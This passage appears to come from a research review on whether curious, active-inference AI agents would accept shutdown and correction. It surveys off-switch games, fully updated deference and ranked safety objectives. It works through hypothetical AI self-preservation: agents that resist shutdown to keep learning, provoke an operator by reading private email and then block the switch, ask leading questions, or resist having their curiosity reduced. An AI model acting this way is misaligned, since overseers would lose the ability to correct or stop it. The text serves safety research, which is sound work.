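If the assistant always waits for permission, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person even though both want the same thing.

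If the assistant had never inspected the code, it would have known nothing that the person didn't, and could have deferred every time. If it could tell the person which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would rise to 2. Built-in curiosity gives the assistant a reason to inspect the code but no reason to report what it finds, because the information term counts only the assistant's own learning. Making the assistant less curious would not reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues prove that in some games an agent defers less when it knows less, or when the person knows more.

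### The problem of fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision, so the robot cannot learn about the person in any other way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), develops this into a general objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*.

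Suppose an agent is uncertain about its goal and would score 0.5 on it by acting on its best guess. If people switched the agent off and pursued their own aims, they would score 0.8 on the same goal, so the agent allows the shutdown. But if it could avoid shutdown, study people until it understood the goal, and then score 0.95, it would do that instead. An agent that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

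The 0.95 is measured by the agent's own standard, which may be badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that was meant to pursue human preferences but ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it has some reason to listen to people. Once it asks and they answer "red", it no longer needs to listen to them.

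Yudkowsky argues against trying to keep such an agent deferential by preventing it from ever learning enough about the goal. The agent defers only if it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If it can learn nothing about the goal from their behaviour, it has no reason to think that they would serve the goal better than it would. An agent whose doubts can never be resolved will average over the possible goals and act as if it had a fixed one. Yudkowsky suggests that a solution might require an agent that expects its conclusions to be wrong even after considering all the evidence, but he does not know how to build one.

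Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, answered the objection in an exchange published by Astral Codex Ten. He treats "keep observing" as one more action the agent could propose to people. Observing is not a problem if it is certain to be harmless, and if it might cause harm, the agent has the usual reason to let people decide. He also thinks the paperclip story depends on an agent that gave zero probability to everything people actually want. If the agent's final idea of human values were only 0.1% off, he thinks people would probably still be far better off than they could be by their own efforts.

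Yudkowsky responded that an agent stops exploring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. In his view, any rule for learning human values that someone can state today would settle on something far from what people want. A perfect rule would produce an agent that did the right thing but still wouldn't let anyone switch it off. According to the article, the disagreement depends on whether the agent's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct.

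Curiosity doesn't remove that danger, because it only helps an agent choose among the hypotheses already in its model. It also makes continued observation more attractive, the option that worries Yudkowsky.

Work on assistance games, the family of models that includes the off-switch game, shows how large this effect could be. In these games, an assistant has to infer a goal it shares with a person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) studies an environment with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An agent that considered them all equally likely would have about 921 nats to learn. It might keep consulting people for a long time, but it would also have a lot to lose if they switched it off before it had finished.

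### Learning about people without asking them

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns its goals from people has an incentive to manipulate those people into changing its goals in ways that remove obstacles to a higher score.

Built-in curiosity gives an agent a further motive to resist shutdown, because it can learn from people's reactions. This argument doesn't appear in the published work on active inference and shutdown, but it follows from the formula. An earlier example showed that putting someone under pressure could reveal more than asking what they would do, and an agent could test its operator in the same way. Suppose it thinks its operator is equally likely to switch it off or leave it on if it reads private email. It can find out, gaining 0.69 nats of information, by opening the email and watching the operator. If the operator then switches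 it off, it learns nothing more. If only information counts, its best plan is to provoke the operator and then block the switch.

That plan would violate both of Thornley's conditions, since the agent would cause an attempt to shut it down and then prevent it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, because perhaps an agent should encourage people to stop it if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Without that ban, a designer would need another rule against provocation. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer, which would rule out the email experiment.

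Curiosity can also discourage manipulation. Suppose designers give an agent preferences of 0.60 for approval, 0.39 for silence and 0.01 for a correction. It can ask an honest question, which is equally likely to bring approval or a correction, or a leading question that always brings approval. The honest question scores 1.86 and the leading one 0.51, and lower is better, so the agent asks the leading question. It would prefer the honest one only if its curiosity coefficient were above about 3. If the agent had no preference among people's responses, it would choose the honest question at any positive level of curiosity, because only that question could give it information. A designer who wants curiosity to make feedback more honest should therefore avoid giving the agent preferences about which feedback it receives.

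### What a curious agent loses at shutdown

Freedman and Gleave (2022) observe in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* that an agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown because it could no longer "observe and learn" afterward. Their agent wants to learn so that it can act better later. An active inference agent would also want to keep learning for its own sake.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied four kinds of agent: those that seek reward, a particular goal, correct predictions or knowledge. Each has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its observations. All but the knowledge seeker use the box to fake success. When the environment can also alter the agents' code, the reward seeker behaves as if its only task were to survive, because it must remain intact to keep feeding itself rewards.

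The knowledge seeker avoids the box because it learns nothing from faked observations. It also tries to survive, because it must stay intact to keep choosing intelligently, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best suited to general intelligence. The result for corrigibility is mixed, because such an agent wouldn't blind itself to human feedback but would have a reason to stop people from changing its code. The arguments are informal and concern idealised agents that no computer could run. These agents also want only knowledge, whereas an active inference agent's other preferences could outweigh its curiosity.

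The example of the coin that someone tosses under a cup every minute shows how strong those preferences would have to be. Suppose the agent's preferences treat being off as equivalent to an uneventful minute of work. If it stays on for ten more minutes, it learns the results of ten tosses, or 6.9 nats. At a β of 1, it will comply with shutdown only if resisting is at least 1,024 times less preferred than complying. For twenty minutes, the factor is about a million. A short planning horizon offers some protection, because an agent that plans only a minute ahead needs a factor of just 2. Having little left to learn also helps. If the agent is uncertain only about which of eight unchanging states it is in, a factor of 8 is enough however long it would otherwise have run.

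These figures assume that the score continues to count the minutes after shutdown. If it stops counting when the agent is off, the agent may want to be shut down. Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a related result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They treat death as a state with zero reward, and find that agents avoid it if their rewards are positive numbers and seek it if their rewards are negative. An active inference agent's preferences over a list of possible outcomes can only add penalties, because no probability exceeds 1, while information can only reduce the score. With the T-maze preferences, a neutral minute therefore scores as follows:

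| What the agent can learn each minute | Score for staying on | Score for being off | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0 | Off |
| One coin toss | 0.25 | 0 | Off |
| Two coin tosses | −0.45 | 0 | On |

The same agent would seek shutdown in a dull place and resist it in an interesting one. Thornley wants neither tendency, and Martin, Everitt and Hutter warn that a suicidal agent is also a safety risk.

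People may want to correct an agent without switching it off, and curiosity gives the agent more reason to resist some corrections than others. The information term contains no preferences, so changing the agent's preferences lowers that term only if the change leads it to learn less. But if designers halved β to reduce the curiosity of the agent that gave up a guaranteed reward to learn a useless fact, it would take the reward in future. By its present score, each such choice would be 0.26 nats worse, so a hundred of them would lower its total by 26 nats. An agent that understood this would have a reason to stop its designers from making it less curious. They could avoid the conflict by building the reduction into its objective from the start.

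### Whether minimising surprise helps

Wen argues that the drive to minimise surprise "promotes corrigibility and responsiveness to corrective feedback". A correction shows that something in the agent's model is wrong, and revising the model can reduce future surprise. But an agent can also reduce surprise by changing the world to match its expectations, as a person who expects a cup of tea can do by reaching for one. An agent that expects to continue its work could make that expectation come true by disabling its off switch. Kapelko draws on the same theory but describes minimising surprise as a way for an agent to avoid death.

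Wen illustrates the self-preservation that might emerge with an imagined agent whose model of colours has a 12% error rate. The agent recommends gradual updates to preserve its 92% accuracy at detecting shapes. This may be good advice, but the agent is also arguing for a slower correction.

A designer could make shutdown the expected outcome whenever someone requests it, for example by giving shutdown a preference of 0.99 then. Obeying would carry a penalty of only 0.01, while staying on would carry one of at least 4.61. The agent would comply unless it could learn more than about 4.6 nats per step by disobeying. But the scores would be almost the same as in the coin-toss table, so the agent would still have a reason to provoke a request when there was little to learn and to prevent one when there was a lot.

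Some alignment writers suggest making people part of the agent's Markov blanket, the boundary through which an agent senses and affects the world. The agent would perceive everything by talking to people, so its curiosity would give it a reason to keep them able and willing to talk. But people would also be its only instruments, and it would have a reason to improve them. It might press them for answers or persuade them to investigate things for it. Depending on people would not make it want what they want, and they could still switch it off before it had learned all it could.

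The same writers worry that an agent might come to believe that it is, above all, a minimiser of free energy, and let this belief override whatever its designers told it to value. It might form the belief just by reading about active inference. If an agent keeps its predictions separate from its preferences, the belief would be only a prediction and would not change what the agent wants. The worry is more serious for designs that blur the distinction, because an agent that treated the belief as a preference would try to remain a minimiser of free energy, which shutdown or a change of objective would prevent.

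### Ranking deference above curiosity

Another approach is to make deference a goal in itself, so that it doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) argues that an AI system should accept human direction even if its code contains some errors. In the off-switch game, the guarantee of deference depends on the agent having suitable beliefs about what people value. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises Carey's argument, recommends systems that would obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

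*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) replaces the single objective with five: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and task performance. Deference ranks highest, and the weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower objective makes up for a loss on a higher one. The paper proves that the probability of violating a safety property stays bounded even if the agent has learned each objective imperfectly and plans imperfectly.

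*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of an assistance game. Each of the agent's acts combines a task action with a choice about whether to shut down, and the agent's preferences about one should not depend on its preferences about the other. Non-Archimedean utilities are scales on which no amount of a lesser good adds up to a greater one.

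Neither paper is about active inference, but the ranking suits a curious agent because the standard formula puts curiosity and every other preference on one scale. A designer could put the information term at the bottom of the ranking, so that the agent explored only in ways compatible with deference. If the designer used finite weights instead, the gap would have to exceed the most information the agent could gain by resisting. For an agent choosing among eight unchanging states, 2.1 nats would be enough. The agent with the locked thousand-byte file would need a gap of more than 5,545 nats. For an agent in a world that keeps changing, no finite gap would be enough unless the agent had a limited planning horizon or discounted the future.

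### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published a simulation of an active inference agent facing shutdown or correction by a person. Wen has only proposed tests. The maze and game agents in earlier sections have no off switch in their models, so their behaviour is no evidence about whether they would protect one.

Researchers have begun testing whether language models resist shutdown. *ShutdownMod* (2026) shows how to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, and Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported in 2026 that unfinished tasks lead some of the most capable models to resist shutdown. A small experiment could test active inference agents in a comparable way. An experimenter could add an operator and an off switch to the T-maze, let the agent disable the switch, and vary β, the planning horizon and how much the agent still has to learn. If the arguments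 about lost learning are right, the agent should disable the switch more often as each of these increases.
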